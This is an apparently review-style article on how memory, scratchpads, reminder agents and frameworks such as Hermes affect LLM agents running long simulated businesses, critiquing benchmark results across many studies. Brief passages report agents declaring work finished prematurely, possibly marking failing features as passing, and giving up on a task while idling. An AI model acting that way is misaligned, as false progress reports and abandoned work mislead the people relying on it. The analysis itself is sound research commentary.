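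The smaller losses could easily be noise. Khanal and colleagues give no margins of error for these differences, but their margins for the share of long tasks completed are mostly plus or minus 7 to 10 percentage points. The models that lost ground also differed between the full study and an earlier trial with 19 tasks. In the trial, Llama 3.3 70B lost 0.13 with the scratchpad and Qwen3 32B lost 0.09, while Mistral Nemo gained 0.05. In the full study, Llama and Qwen3 lost almost nothing and Mistral Nemo lost 0.06.

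Still, no model gained from the scratchpad. If it made no difference and each result were a coin flip, all ten models would do worse with it about one time in a thousand. The results aren't independent, because the models worked on the same tasks, but it would be hard to argue from this table that the scratchpad helped.

The more important limitation is that the agents had little to store. Tasks that take a person a long time often take an agent only a few steps. Khanal and colleagues found that some document tasks that take a person 45 to 60 minutes need only four to eight tool calls, while software tasks that take a person equally long need 15 to 25. The program stopped every run at a fixed number of steps, which the paper gives as 50 in one place and 70 in another. It also sent the model the conversation history at each step, so an agent that found a fact at step 5 could usually still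 see it at step 25, even without a note.

The notes also counted toward the limit of 120,000 input tokens per run. If the program resends 1,000 tokens of notes at each of 40 steps, they use 40,000 tokens, a third of the limit. Writing the notes takes steps too. Under a limit like this, a scratchpad could lower the score even if every note were useful. Khanal and colleagues blame the overhead of note-taking for the losses. Their explanation is plausible, and a developer could test it by giving the scratchpad version a higher token limit.

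*WebChoreArena* (2025), a web-browsing benchmark, ran a smaller test on 169 tasks that require an agent to keep track of a lot of information. It told agents they could use a scratchpad page for notes and found no significant effect. But GPT-5 used the page in only 12 of the tasks, and Gemini in 29. Even if the notes had turned all 12 of GPT-5's tasks from failures into successes, its success rate would have risen by only seven percentage points. The offer also made some agents do worse, because they opened the scratchpad for no reason or went from there to an unrelated page and failed the task.

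Neither experiment is much of a guide to a job that runs for months. Khanal and colleagues tested agents that could see nearly everything they had done, and the agents in *WebChoreArena* mostly did not use the scratchpad. A fairer test would use a job in which the agent needs old information it can no longer see.

### A startup in which the agent forgets after 20 turns

In *YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026), an agent runs a simulated startup for a year with $200,000 and eight employees. It chooses contracts from a market, assigns staff to them and has to meet the deadlines. Finishing a contract brings in money but also raises the salaries of everyone who worked on it, so the payroll keeps growing. Completing several contracts for the same client builds trust, which cuts the work on that client's later contracts by up to half.

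About a third of the clients are dishonest. Once the agent accepts a contract from one of them, the amount of work at least triples, which makes the deadline almost impossible to meet. Missing a deadline costs the agent 35% of the advertised fee. These clients pay well and nothing marks them as dishonest, so the agent has to notice which clients' jobs keep failing.

The model sees only the last 20 turns of a run that lasts hundreds, though one turn can include several commands. The scratchpad is in the prompt at every turn, as it was for Khanal and colleagues' agents. If a client cheats an agent in February and the agent writes down the client's name, it can still see that name in August.

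He and colleagues ran 12 models three times each. Claude Opus 4.6 finished with an average of $1.27 million, GLM-5 with $1.21 million and GPT-5.4 with just over $1 million. They count these three as the only models that consistently grew their capital, although two others ended above $200,000 on average. The other seven lost money, and most of those went bankrupt in two of their three runs. The best three took far fewer contracts from dishonest clients, and their notes included instructions to avoid those clients, while two-thirds of all runs had no such blacklist.

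He and colleagues describe scratchpad use as the strongest predictor of success. In their figures, the correlation between the 12 models' rankings by notes written per 100 turns and by final funds is about 0.66, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relationship. GPT-5.4 wrote 10.6 notes per 100 turns and Opus wrote 5.6, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Nano wrote almost none and lost money.

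But a correlation across models can't show that the notes caused the success, because the models differ in other ways. A model that is good at planning may write useful notes and also assign the right staff, check how much work a contract involves and avoid taking on too much. It might do nearly as well without the scratchpad. The same data suggest something like this, because the successful models tended to do more of nearly everything. The number of commands a model issues per turn has a correlation of about 0.58 with its final funds, almost as high as the figure for notes.

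There are also clear exceptions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote notes more often than GLM-5 but finished with an average of $103,000 and went bankrupt twice. Kimi K2.5 wrote about one note every 170 turns but came fourth. Gemini 3 Flash wrote about two notes per run and failed all 12 contracts it accepted from dishonest clients, but it still averaged $394,000 and never went bankrupt.

The study by He and colleagues didn't compare Opus or GPT-5.4 with and without the scratchpad, so it doesn't show what the scratchpad contributes. Its only ablation gave four models 20, 30, 40 or 50 turns of visible history. Three of the four did best with 30. Going from 20 turns to 30 more than doubled GPT-5.4 Mini's final funds and raised Gemini 3 Flash's by 27%. GPT-5.4 did best with 20, and with 30 it issued fewer commands per turn and got less work done. All four did worse when the history was longer than their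 best setting, which suggests that forgetting wasn't the only problem.

Removing the scratchpad might also do less damage than expected, because the agent has one command that lists how many jobs have succeeded and failed for each client and another that prints every transaction. He and colleagues call the scratchpad the agent's only way of keeping information beyond the 20-turn limit, but an agent with no notes could still check a client's record before signing a contract, and that record, unlike the agent's own notes, is always complete and up to date.

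### Four kinds of memory in a year-long shop

*EcoGym* (Hu, Xia and colleagues, 2026) compares the same models with and without added memory over a simulated year. One of its three environments is a simpler shop based on Vending-Bench. The agent looks up products, orders them and sets prices, taking at most four actions a day. It doesn't have to write emails or instruct a sub-agent. The standard agent sees its last 128 steps, which cover about a month if it takes four actions every day.

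Hu and colleagues tested four additions:

- Working memory keeps the latest exchanges word for word and compresses older ones before they drop out.
- Symbolic memory is closer to a set of accounts. A separate component reads each step, extracts figures such as the cash balance and the current plan, and puts them into the prompt as a table.
- Episodic memory stores pieces of history in a vector database and retrieves those that are most similar to the current situation, with a preference for recent ones.
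- Mem0 is a commercial memory product.

The score for a piece of episodic memory *m*, given a query *q*, is

Score(q, m) = cos(e_q, e_m) × exp(−λΔt)

Here e_q and e_m are the lists of numbers that represent the two texts, and their cosine is close to 1 when the texts have similar meanings. Δt is the age of the memory, and λ sets how quickly memories fade. In June, a warning from January therefore has to match the situation much more closely than one from the previous week to be retrieved.

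Both models ended the year with a higher net worth under every kind of memory:

| Model | No added memory | Working | Symbolic | Episodic | Mem0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5,675 | 10,099 | 9,661 | 8,127 | 7,360 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 11,274 | 13,679 | 15,567 | 18,939 | 15,406 |

The gains range from 21% to 78%. This is the best evidence so far that added memory helps in a simulated business, but variation between runs weakens it. Without added memory, each model's net worth had a standard deviation of about 4,100 across runs. Hu and colleagues don't state how many times they ran the versions with memory. If they ran each version five times, as they did for those without, and the results varied as much, the difference between two averages would have a standard error of about 2,600. Only one of the eight gains, Gemini 3 Pro's 7,665 with episodic memory, is more than twice that,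 and with fewer runs even that gain could be due to chance.

All eight results were improvements, but the four for each model share one baseline, so they are not independent. If Gemini 3 Flash did unusually badly in its runs without memory, all four of its memory versions would look good. The best kind of memory differed between the two models and, for Gemini 3 Pro, between environments. In a simulation of freelance work, working memory made Gemini 3 Pro perform worse.

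Hu and colleagues publish no breakdown dates for the versions with memory, so even if the gains are real, it is unclear whether memory increased output, delayed breakdown or did both.

In a third environment, where the agent manages an online platform, they also varied how much history the agent could see, from 32 to 1,024 steps. Gemini 3 Pro did best with 128 steps and got steadily worse with more. Gemini 3 Flash improved at first, then declined, then recovered at 1,024. Together with the results from Vending-Bench and YC-Bench, this makes it unlikely that a developer can replace a memory tool just by showing the model more history.

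The kinds of memory in EcoGym differ from an ordinary scratchpad because the scaffold decides what to store and puts it in front of the model. The agents in Vending-Bench had to decide what to store and retrieve it themselves. That may partly explain why EcoGym's results look better, but no experiment has compared the two approaches in the same shop.

### From writing a note to acting on it

He and colleagues describe long-term coherence as a chain of steps: the agent has to notice something, record it, retrieve it and act on it. An experiment that only compares agents with and without a notebook can't show which step failed, but researchers can often find it in the logs.

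Agents often don't write any notes. GPT-5 did not use the scratchpad in 157 of the 169 tasks in *WebChoreArena*, so a better database would not have helped in those tasks.

An agent that does write notes can make them worse by revising them. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) finds that models can often use a single past experience but don't reliably turn many experiences into a good general rule. Agents that could choose what to do with their records mostly left them unedited, and did better than agents that had to merge theirs into summaries. Unedited records keep growing, though, so agents can't keep all of them indefinitely.

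One way around the problem is to save everything and let the agent search it. *PRO-LONG* (2026) gave a coding agent that plays long games a complete log of its past moves to search with small programs. With GPT-5.5 as the model, the agent scored 41.2% across 25 games, against 24.0% without the log. Removing its tools for writing and editing files, which it would mainly need for its own notes, lowered the score by only 2.9 points. The agent without a log relied much more on notes, and it lost about four points when its files didn't carry over from one model call to the next. So notes helped, but mostly when the agent had no better record. The agent with the log spent most of its tool calls looking things up.

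Reading notes is the easiest step to automate. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never opened its daily summaries, so they were useless as storage. YC-Bench avoids this problem by putting the agent's notes into every prompt, but outdated notes then keep appearing too. In one run, Claude Sonnet 4.6's notes still listed a balance of $152,000 when the company was $3,000 in debt, even though every turn began with a status report that gave the true figure.

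Some of the most capable note-takers failed to act on their notes. At turn 7 of one run, Sonnet 4.6 wrote down a correct formula for checking whether its staff could finish a job in time, along with a rule to take one job at a time. At turn 8 it accepted four jobs without inspecting any of them. Over the whole run it averaged seven open jobs at once, and 41% of its failed jobs would have succeeded if all eight employees had worked on them. Grok 4.20 wrote that it had a month of cash left, and later, with six days of cash left, it took a job from a client whose previous jobs had all failed. Even Opus, which rewrote its notes about 34 times per run, once accepted a contract from a client it had blacklisted.

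*MemArbiter* (2026) calls this the "Memory-Action Gap", meaning the information is available to the memory system but doesn't guide what the agent does. It proposes sorting memories by function, such as goals, constraints and past events, and managing each type differently when building the prompt.

A developer can therefore read the logs to find the step where an agent failed. Sonnet 4.6's rule about taking one job at a time was in the prompt when the agent broke it. A few lines of code that refused a second job while the first was open would have enforced the rule.

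## Choosing what the agent is reminded of, and when

YC-Bench puts all of an agent's notes into every prompt. That works while the notes fit on a page or two, but an agent that has run a shop for six months may have thousands, and they would soon fill the context window. The system then needs a way to choose which stored facts go back into the prompt, and at which step.

### Four ways to bring a fact back

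Suppose a supplier emails the vending agent in January to say it will be closed for all of August. By late July the email is no longer in the context window, and the agent is about to order August's drinks from that supplier.

An agent with a search tool has to look up the supplier before it orders. With Anthropic's *Memory tool*, for example, the agent saves files to a directory and reads them on demand. A file takes up almost no context until the agent opens it. But an agent that sees nothing wrong with a supplier has no reason to search, and a search can also miss the relevant record. *MemoryArena* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had bought a compact soundbar and then needed a wall mount for the television. Its search returned the compatibility rules but not the record of the soundbar, so it bought a low-profile mount, which the rules excluded for compact soundbars.

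A scaffold that shows all notes at every step would include the closure in the July prompt. But every note uses tokens each time, and the relevant line can get lost among the rest. In a MemoryArena travel task, an agent had to find a breakfast priced within 10% of another traveler's $48 lunch. With the full history in its prompt, about 20,000 characters, it chose a restaurant that cost $19. An agent whose memory system had cut the history to about 3,000 characters found one for $45. GPT-4o mini also did worse in Vending-Bench when it saw more history.

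A scaffold that summarizes old history preserves the mention of the closure only if every summary includes it. If each summary has a 90% chance of including it, the chance that it survives 20 summaries is 12%. Deleting old tool results, an option in Anthropic's *Context editing*, is safer for anything the agent can fetch again, such as a stock list. The software engineering blog Irrational Exuberance describes saving the old context as a file after each summary so that the agent can still open it, though the agent must then realize that something is missing.

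Finally, a second process can watch the agent's recent steps and insert a reminder about August just before the order goes out. The agent doesn't have to remember to search, and the prompt stays short. But the second process needs its own model calls, and it can remind the agent of something false or irrelevant.

### Does active memory beat a long context window?

The results in the MemoryArena paper don't support Du's claim that, in MemoryArena, replacing an active memory system with long context alone cut task completion from over 80% to roughly 45%. The highest success rate of any system in any domain was 63%, on a set of 20 physics problems. Averaged over all five domains, GPT-5-mini completed slightly more tasks with its full history in the prompt (16%) than with any of five dedicated memory systems (12% to 14%).

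The benchmark has 701 tasks, each a chain of subtasks in separate sessions. An agent might buy six products that have to fit together, or plan a trip for several travelers whose requests refer to one another's plans. The long-context agent gets a verbatim record of the earlier sessions, while the others get whatever their memory systems retrieve at the start of each subtask.

Memory systems improved results in web research but worsened them in travel planning. In web research, where a single subtask could produce more than 120,000 tokens, GPT-5-mini succeeded in 6% of tasks with the full history, 10% to 24% with a memory system, and 28% with plain keyword search over the raw records. In travel planning, where the agent needed exact details from earlier plans, it earned a partial-credit score of 0.52 with the full history and between 0 and 0.36 with a memory system. The gap was wider with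 Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the agent, which scored 0.89 with the full history and 0.15 and 0.12 with the two memory systems tested.

Memory therefore seems to help once the history is too long for the model to use well, and to hurt when the model could have read the original history instead. A shop that runs for months is closer to the web research tasks. The memory systems were also slower, averaging 99 to 133 seconds per subtask, compared with 74 for GPT-5-mini alone.

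He, Wang and colleagues also tested near-perfect recall by giving long-context agents the correct results of all earlier subtasks and short descriptions of how to do the work. Success in mathematics rose by 16 percentage points, from 26%. It rose by only 5 points in web research (from 6%) and travel (from 0%), and by less than 2 in shopping. Most tasks still failed, so better recall alone could not have fixed them for this model. In travel planning, the long-context agents met 48% of the constraints at the start of a chain of dependencies but only 15% of those four links later, even though all the information was in the prompt.

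Some models may be too weak to benefit from any kind of memory. *Harness the Memory* (2026) tested several storage methods on the same travel tasks with Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, and every method scored between 2.6% and 4.0% in partial credit.

### Anthropic's tools and handoff files

Anthropic released its memory tool in September 2025 together with context editing, which deletes old material from the agent's context. *Managing context on the Claude Developer Platform* reports that context editing alone improved performance by 29% on Anthropic's internal set of search tasks, and that the two together improved it by 39%. If these are relative gains, a baseline score of 50 would rise to 64.5 with editing and to 69.5 with both. Most of the gain would then have come from editing, with the memory tool raising the score by about another 8%. Anthropic gives no absolute scores and doesn't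 describe the baseline, which makes the figures hard to apply elsewhere.

In a separate 100-turn web search test, context editing cut token use by 84% and let agents finish work that would otherwise have failed when the context window filled up. This counts as delayed breakdown only in comparison with an agent that cannot handle a full window. Dropping the oldest messages, as Vending-Bench does, would also have kept the agent running.

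Anthropic's advice on coding agents rests on observation. *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (November 2025) describes what happened when Claude Opus 4.5 tried to build a copy of the claude.ai website over many context windows, with automatic summaries in between. The agent often attempted too much at once and filled its context window halfway through a feature. The next session then had to guess what the previous one had been doing, because the summary didn't always pass on clear instructions. Later in a project, an agent would see that several features worked and declare the job done.

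The engineers responded by deciding in advance what the agent would find at the start of each session. An initial agent writes a setup script, a progress file and a list of more than 200 features, all marked as failing. In each later session, the agent works on the next piece and leaves an update for the session after it. The list is a good reminder for an agent that tends to stop early, because even when it sees working software, it also sees 150 features still marked as failing. But an agent can mark a feature as passing when it isn't, and the false entry then misleads the agent in every later session.

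Claude Sonnet 4.5 needed the fresh starts with a handoff file that Anthropic used against context anxiety. Opus 4.5 mostly didn't wrap up its work early, so the engineers dropped the restarts and went back to automatic summaries. They give no counts of early stops for either model. Keeping the restarts for Opus 4.5 might have added tokens and delay to fix a problem that the model mostly didn't have.

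### A second model that writes reminders

*Remember When It Matters* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests a separate memory agent that picks reminders for the agent doing the work. The researchers wanted to fix what they call "behavioral state decay", in which a fact stops affecting what the agent does, even if it is still in the context window. The memory agent runs beside the working agent and doesn't change the working agent's instructions or tools.

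At every step, the memory agent reads the task description, the last eight messages and a memory bank. The bank holds stable facts, such as requirements and file locations, and a record of what the working agent has tried and how it turned out. It also has a private status field that only the memory agent sees. The memory agent then goes through two phases:

- In the first phase, it edits the bank through four tools, which update the status, save a fact, save an attempt or delete an entry.
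- In the second, it either writes a short reminder or does nothing. A reminder appears only in the working agent's next prompt.

In one airline task, a customer claimed to have Gold status, but the records listed them as a regular member. The working agent paid compensation based on the claim when it ran without the memory agent. In the run with the memory agent, it was reminded to rely on the verified records.

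This task comes from τ²-Bench, which simulates customer service for an airline, a retailer and a telecom company. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55.0% of the benchmark's 278 tasks alone and 61.8% with Claude Opus 4.6 as its memory agent. On 85 command-line tasks from another benchmark, Terminal-Bench 2.0, the memory agent raised Sonnet's success rate from 37.6% to 45.9%. When Opus both did the tasks and managed the memory, the gain was only about 2.5 percentage points on each benchmark.

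Wu and colleagues then changed parts of the memory agent and reran τ²-Bench with Sonnet. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved in each of the three domains, their average, and the number of tasks solved, calculated from the percentages.

| Version | Airline | Retail | Telecom | Average | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet alone | 68.0 | 49.1 | 55.3 | 57.5 | 153 |
| Full memory agent | 78.0 | 57.0 | 57.9 | 64.3 | 170 |
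| Whole bank shown at every step | 74.0 | 52.6 | 57.9 | 61.5 | 163 |
| A reminder at every step | 72.0 | 58.8 | 59.6 | 63.5 | 171 |
| Reminders without a bank | 62.0 | 54.4 | 66.7 | 61.0 | 169 |
| Mem0 | 68.0 | 59.6 | 58.8 | 62.1 | 169 |

Showing the agent the whole memory bank scored 2.8 points lower than giving it selective reminders. Wu and colleagues take this as evidence that the memory agent has to select what matters now. They may be right, but the gap is only seven tasks, and each version attempted each task once. If the two versions were equally good, chance would produce a gap of seven or more tasks about half the time. The gain over Sonnet alone is harder to explain by chance, especially since scores also rose on Terminal-Bench.

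The cause of that gain is unclear from the table. The version with no memory bank, in which Opus only read the recent messages and commented, solved 169 tasks, one fewer than the full version. Much of the improvement could therefore have come from a stronger model's advice. But Mem0, which only returns the ten stored records that best match a query, also solved 169. The option to say nothing made no visible difference to the total either, since the version that gave a reminder at every step solved 171.

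The memory agent adds at least one Opus call to every step that Sonnet takes. Opus alone solved 66.2% of the τ²-Bench tasks, more than Sonnet did with Opus's help, so a developer who can afford those calls might do better to use Opus as the working agent. A cheaper memory agent is possible but needs training. An untrained 27-billion-parameter model slightly lowered the working agent's score on a set of terminal tasks. After training, the same model raised it from 0.709 to 0.734.

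The reminders sometimes did harm. Wu and colleagues found cases in which the memory agent presented a guess as fact, repeated what the working agent already knew, or raised a concern that led to unnecessary checks.

### Pass rates early and late in a task

*Who Schedules Agent Memory?* (Zhuang, Liu and Ren, November 2026) reports results separately for the early, middle and late parts of each task, which makes it easier to tell whether a method delays breakdown or increases output. It proposes two ways to have something other than the working agent decide when memories are recalled.

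The first method, Hooks, attaches a small program to a stored fact. For the rule "run unit tests before deploying this project", the program checks whether the agent is about to deploy. If so, the scaffold shows the rule and lets the agent revise its action. A model writes the program when it stores the fact, so the check needs no model call.

The other method, Foresight, uses a second model to predict up to four queries the agent will make, based on the task and a list of memory topics. It runs these searches in the background. The agent still has to query its memory, but the results are often ready when it does.

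The main test used 173 tasks in simulated personal apps, with 724 checkpoints in total. A task might involve finding a client's address and then posting a meeting notice. GPT-5.4-mini carried out the tasks, and Qwen3-8B managed the memory. Zhuang and colleagues compared their methods with Mem0 and with DSH, a memory tool for DeepSeek's agent harness, and measured how much the share of checkpoints passed fell from the early to the late stage.

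| Method | Checkpoints passed overall | Drop from early to late stage | Seconds per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0 | 29.5% | 12.2 points | 181 |
| DSH | 36.5% | 3.8 points | 147 |
| Hooks | 41.2% | 0.7 points | 83 |
| Foresight | 44.3% | 3.1 points | 110 |

Mem0's pass rate fell by about a third, from 35.8% early on to 23.6%. In one task, it had stored the details of a notice the agent had posted but failed to return them once the original message had left the context window, so the agent couldn't find the notice again. The pass rate with hooks barely declined, as would be expected if hooks delay breakdown.

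The comparison with DSH is much less clear. Foresight passed more checkpoints than DSH but declined almost as much, so its advantage seems to be higher output rather than a slower decline. The flatter curve for Hooks may be noise. If each stage has about a third of the checkpoints, the margin of error on each drop is around 9 points, and every drop in the table except Mem0's falls within it.

These curves also compare entire memory systems, which differ in what they store as well as when they retrieve it. In a separate test, Zhuang and colleagues gave all four methods the same store and varied only how the agent accessed it. Mem0's approach then scored 35.7% and DSH's 39.2%, while Hooks and Foresight kept their original scores. Foresight's lead over Mem0 shrank from about 15 points to 9, so some of the original difference came from better storage. Zhuang and colleagues didn't publish stage-by-stage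 results for this test, so it's unclear whether timing alone flattens the curve.

Another experiment is better evidence that timing matters. Zhuang and colleagues left Mem0 unchanged but forced an extra search whenever the agent was about to take an action that needed personal information. Mem0's score rose from 29.5% to 35.3%, so the store already contained useful facts that the agent hadn't retrieved in time. The extra searches nearly doubled both the running time and the tokens used for retrieval. DSH gained 2.6 points, with similar increases in both.

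### Reminders in a job that lasts for months

The tasks in Zhuang and colleagues' main test took between one and three minutes on average, and some of their settings would have to change for a shop. Each Hook fires only once per task. If a year of running a shop counts as one task, a Hook that reminds the agent to check an item's cost before offering a discount would fire only before the first discount. Foresight would also use up its limit of four predicted queries per task on the first morning.

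Outdated reminders are also a bigger problem in a long job. The supplier that planned to close in August might write in May to say that it will stay open after all. If the January note is still in memory, a reminder will steer the agent away from a good supplier. The agent might have overlooked the note in a long file, but it is less likely to ignore a warning that appears just as it places the order.

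Both reminder systems can revise their memories. Wu and colleagues' memory agent can delete an entry, and Zhuang and colleagues' system stores the conditions and dates for which a fact applies and replaces the fact when something changes. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) introduced "dreaming", a scheduled process that runs between sessions to review past ones and tidy up the stored memories. All three depend on a model to detect that a new email contradicts an older note. Where possible, an expiry date is simpler. For example, the system can automatically delete a note about this August's closure on 1 September.

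## Full agent frameworks in year-long store simulations

Many developers adopt a ready-made framework with memory, planning, code execution and pages of instructions, instead of adding a memory tool on its own. They want to know whether the whole package keeps an agent working for longer. In MerchantBench, Shi and colleagues had eight models run an online store for 365 simulated days. Each model had three runs in a plain ReAct loop and three in Hermes, a general-purpose agent framework from Nous Research. The agents earned much more with Hermes, but on average they were no better at staying active.

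### What Hermes added

The MerchantBench store holds no stock. When a customer orders something, the program buys it from a supplier and ships it, so the agent's main job is to choose up to 50 products to list and set their prices. The catalog has 98,843 real products from 1688, a Chinese wholesale site. The agent starts with RMB 3,000, a third of it in a locked deposit, and the store closes permanently if fines use up the deposit. The agent often learns of problems late, since a refund or bad review can come up to a week after delivery.

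The experiment can't compare agents with and without memory, because both versions had a memory document that they could read and rewrite using two of the 26 store tools. When the history in the ReAct version reached 160,000 tokens, the program prompted the model to save important information, then cut the history to the latest 30,000 tokens. The Hermes version summarized old history instead.

Hermes also puts the agent's saved memories into every prompt and lets the agent search past sessions, keep a to-do list, run code and delegate work to subagents. The agent can write, revise and reload files of instructions called skills. The system prompt is far longer than the ReAct version's and tells the agent to keep working until the task is complete. Much of what Hermes adds has nothing to do with shops, such as a built-in skill that controls Philips Hue lights. Any of the useful parts, or the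 longer prompt, could have made the difference.

The logs narrow this down a little. Code execution can't explain the gains of GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.7-Plus, which never used it and still ended with 64% and 42% more than in the ReAct loop. It may have helped GPT-5.6 Sol, which used code in its first turn to price 50 products at once. For a product that cost c, the formula was

p = max(1.7c, c + 6)

rounded up to a price ending in 0.9, so an item that cost RMB 10 sold for RMB 17.90. Skills are harder to judge. Seven of the eight models wrote at least one skill for running the store. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote none, relied on its memory instead, and gained 11.5%. Kimi K2.6 wrote one in every run and was the only model that did worse with Hermes.

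*Continual-ARC* (2026) separates these parts better, though not in a store. It compares Hermes with and without memory and skills carried over between tasks. On tasks the agent had seen before, carrying them over had no measurable effect. The agent loaded a skill almost every time, as the Hermes prompt requires, but used its code tool only two or three times per task, compared with 8 to 15 times without the carried-over memory and skills. In a store, too, a mandatory skill might displace something the agent would otherwise have done.

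### Higher earnings without longer activity

The table shows average final net assets, in thousands of RMB, and the sustained window rate. The agent gets two turns a day, and the sustained window rate is the share of those turns with at least one store tool call during the least active 30 days of a run.

| Model | Net assets, ReAct | Net assets, Hermes | Sustained rate, ReAct | Sustained rate, Hermes |
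|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 40.9 | 52.9 | 99.4% | 66.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.9 | 35.6 | 45.0% | 31.7% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 20.7 | 59.5 | 11.1% | 22.2% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 20.7 | 29.4 | 52.2% | 19.4% |
| GLM-5.2 | 25.7 | 42.3 | 53.3% | 62.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 6.6 | 16.7 | 30.6% | 33.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 14.5 | 24.7 | 40.6% | 62.2% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 25.0 | 24.0 | 10.6% | 17.8% |
| Mean | 23.2 | 35.6 | 42.9% | 39.4% |

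Hermes raised mean net assets by 53.3% and helped seven of the eight models. If it had no effect and each model were equally likely to do better or worse, seven or more would improve about one time in 28, so the gain is probably real. Its size is less certain because 39% of it comes from Qwen3.7-Max, whose results with Hermes had a standard deviation of 55% of the mean across runs. Without that model, the gain is 36%.

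The extra money came from volume, as agents in Hermes took 71% more orders at slightly lower margins. They kept an average of 44 products listed, up from 35. Service didn't get worse. About 14% of orders went wrong in both versions, and fines per order were almost identical.

The sustained window rate, however, rose for five models and fell for three, and its mean dropped from 42.9% to 39.4%. That drop is small compared with the variation between models, so it doesn't show that Hermes made agents less persistent. The data would also fit an average improvement of ten points. But they don't show a general improvement, which a framework that prevented slumps in most models should have produced.

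The rate would not reveal a slump that Hermes had only postponed. Monthly activity, which gives some idea of the timing, shows that several Hermes agents still wound down. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, went from 46 listed products to eight by the end of the year. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was an exception and stayed active in 70% to 87% of its turns throughout.

Earnings can rise while activity doesn't because a listed product goes on selling by itself. The simulator sets the expected orders per hour for each listing as

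λ = D × w × r × ℓ × (p / p₀)^(−ε)

where D is the product's demand that day, w is the share that falls in that hour, and r depends on the store's rating. The last term reduces orders as the price p rises above a reference price p₀, with ε setting how sensitive customers are. The exposure ℓ starts at 0.2, reaches 1 after 14 days and then declines slowly, to about 0.5 after 102 days. An agent that fills its shelf in June and then does very little will still take orders in September. A scaffold that helps the agent build a better shelf early on can therefore raise the final balance without keeping the agent at work any longer, which makes the Hermes result an output gain.

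The average hides large differences between models, as two of them show. In the ReAct loop, Qwen3.7-Max was active in 68% of its turns in the first quarter of the year and 23% in the last. Much of its remaining activity was reactive, with checks for supplier problems growing from 14% to 34% of its tool calls. With Hermes, its activity fell less, from 62% to 37%, and it earned almost three times as much. Hermes may well have delayed breakdown for this model, but three runs of each version are weak evidence.

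By contrast, GPT-5.6 Sol earned 29% more with Hermes, but its sustained window rate fell from 99.4% to 66.1%. The Hermes version worked in almost all of its turns through February, but in only 81% in April and 77% in May. The ReAct version had no such decline.

### Are quieter agents more efficient?

Skipping turns with Hermes could be a good thing, since checking the store twice a day wastes tokens if the shelf is full and the prices are right. GPT-5.6 Sol fits this description fairly well. With Hermes, it made a third fewer store tool calls, kept all 50 slots full and ended up with more money.

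Shi and colleagues' human participants provide a useful test of this argument. Three people with no experience running an online store each played the full year. They made at least one tool call in every turn, even in their least active month, and finished with RMB 217,610 on average. The best agent, Qwen3.7-Max in Hermes, reached 27.3% of that. So the agents were skipping turns when they had yet to earn most of the available profit.

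The humans also used those turns to move to more expensive products as their cash grew, go back to cheaper ones when that didn't pay, and change their selection with the seasons. When a popular product caused too many refunds, they removed it and searched for a similar one. GLM-5.2, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K2.6 sold in much the same price range all year.

Being active isn't enough to do well, though. The rule-based script that matched the humans' rate of 100% did little more than replace slow sellers. It finished with RMB 24,480, and six of the eight models earned more than that with Hermes. Efficiency could explain part of what happened with GPT-5.6 Sol, but it can't explain one Kimi K2.6 run in Hermes, in which the agent decided on day 104 that the store couldn't recover and then took no action in 355 of its remaining 523 turns.

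### Errors that memory kept alive

Hermes instructs agents to write their memories as statements of fact and includes them in every prompt, so mistaken memories are also presented to the model as fact. In one Hermes run, Claude Opus 4.8 concluded that removing weak products would concentrate customer traffic on the others. Its store went from 47 listings on day 54 to three on day 322.

The theory was wrong. Under the formula for λ, a listing's orders don't depend on how many other products the store sells, so each removal only lost that product's sales. The task prompt also included a warning that empty shelf slots reduce exposure. The agent had no obvious sign of its mistake as the shelf shrank, because it could always blame low sales on the weak products that were left.

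Claude Opus 4.8 also kept a small shelf in the ReAct loop, averaging 24 products against 22 in Hermes, so the cause may be the model's tendency to drop products rather than the framework's memory. But the ReAct version also had a memory document, so it too could have preserved a bad theory.

A Qwen3.7-Max run in Hermes had a shorter lapse. On day 282, the agent misremembered day 285 as the end of the simulation and stopped filling empty slots, with 83 days left. Its instructions gave the correct length of 365 days. The agent recovered once day 285 had passed and the store was still open. No such date could expose the mistake in the theory about traffic, which could persist until the agent tested it. The agent could have done so cheaply by removing ten products for two weeks and checking whether the others sold more.

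These are two anecdotes from 24 Hermes runs, and neither shows what would have happened without the memory. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) comes closer to showing this, in a simulated world where agents build towers out of blocks. One agent's memory file contained the belief that placing blocks was unreliable and that it should throw them instead. When the researchers erased every mention of this belief, the agent built significantly taller towers. The model and the world were the same, so the stored belief had been keeping its towers shorter.

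Correcting memories is also hard. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) audited what Hermes had stored after conversations in which users changed their minds, and found that it kept outdated values in 27% to 47% of cases. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) points out that even deleting the original mistake may not be enough, because the agent may already have acted on it and written new memories based on the results. In the store, deleting the theory about traffic in December would still leave a nearly empty shelf and months of notes about products that "failed".

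### RetailBench and the organization of the day

Hermes mostly gives an agent more tools. The frameworks in *RetailBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) change the order in which the agent thinks and acts. The agent runs a supermarket, where it orders stock, chooses suppliers, sets prices and pays rent every day. In the March 2026 version of the paper, a run ends when the store fails to pay its rent for five days in a row. The researchers had found plain ReAct agents too unstable for the main comparison and tested four alternatives:

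- Evolving Strategy & Execution, their own framework, splits each day in two. The agent first studies the store and updates a written strategy that carries over from day to day. It then places orders and changes prices, and can't alter the strategy while doing so.
- Day-level Reflection has the model write a long review each evening, which replaces the previous one and guides the following days.
- Step-level Reflection does this after every action.
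- Plan-and-Act separates making a plan from carrying it out.

Three models tried all four in the easiest of the three environments. The table shows how many days their stores lasted on average.

| Model | Evolving Strategy & Execution | Day-level Reflection | Step-level Reflection | Plan-and-Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 52.4 | 55.0 | 51.7 | 48.3 |
| Kimi K2 | 54.3 | 58.3 | 51.7 | 48.7 |
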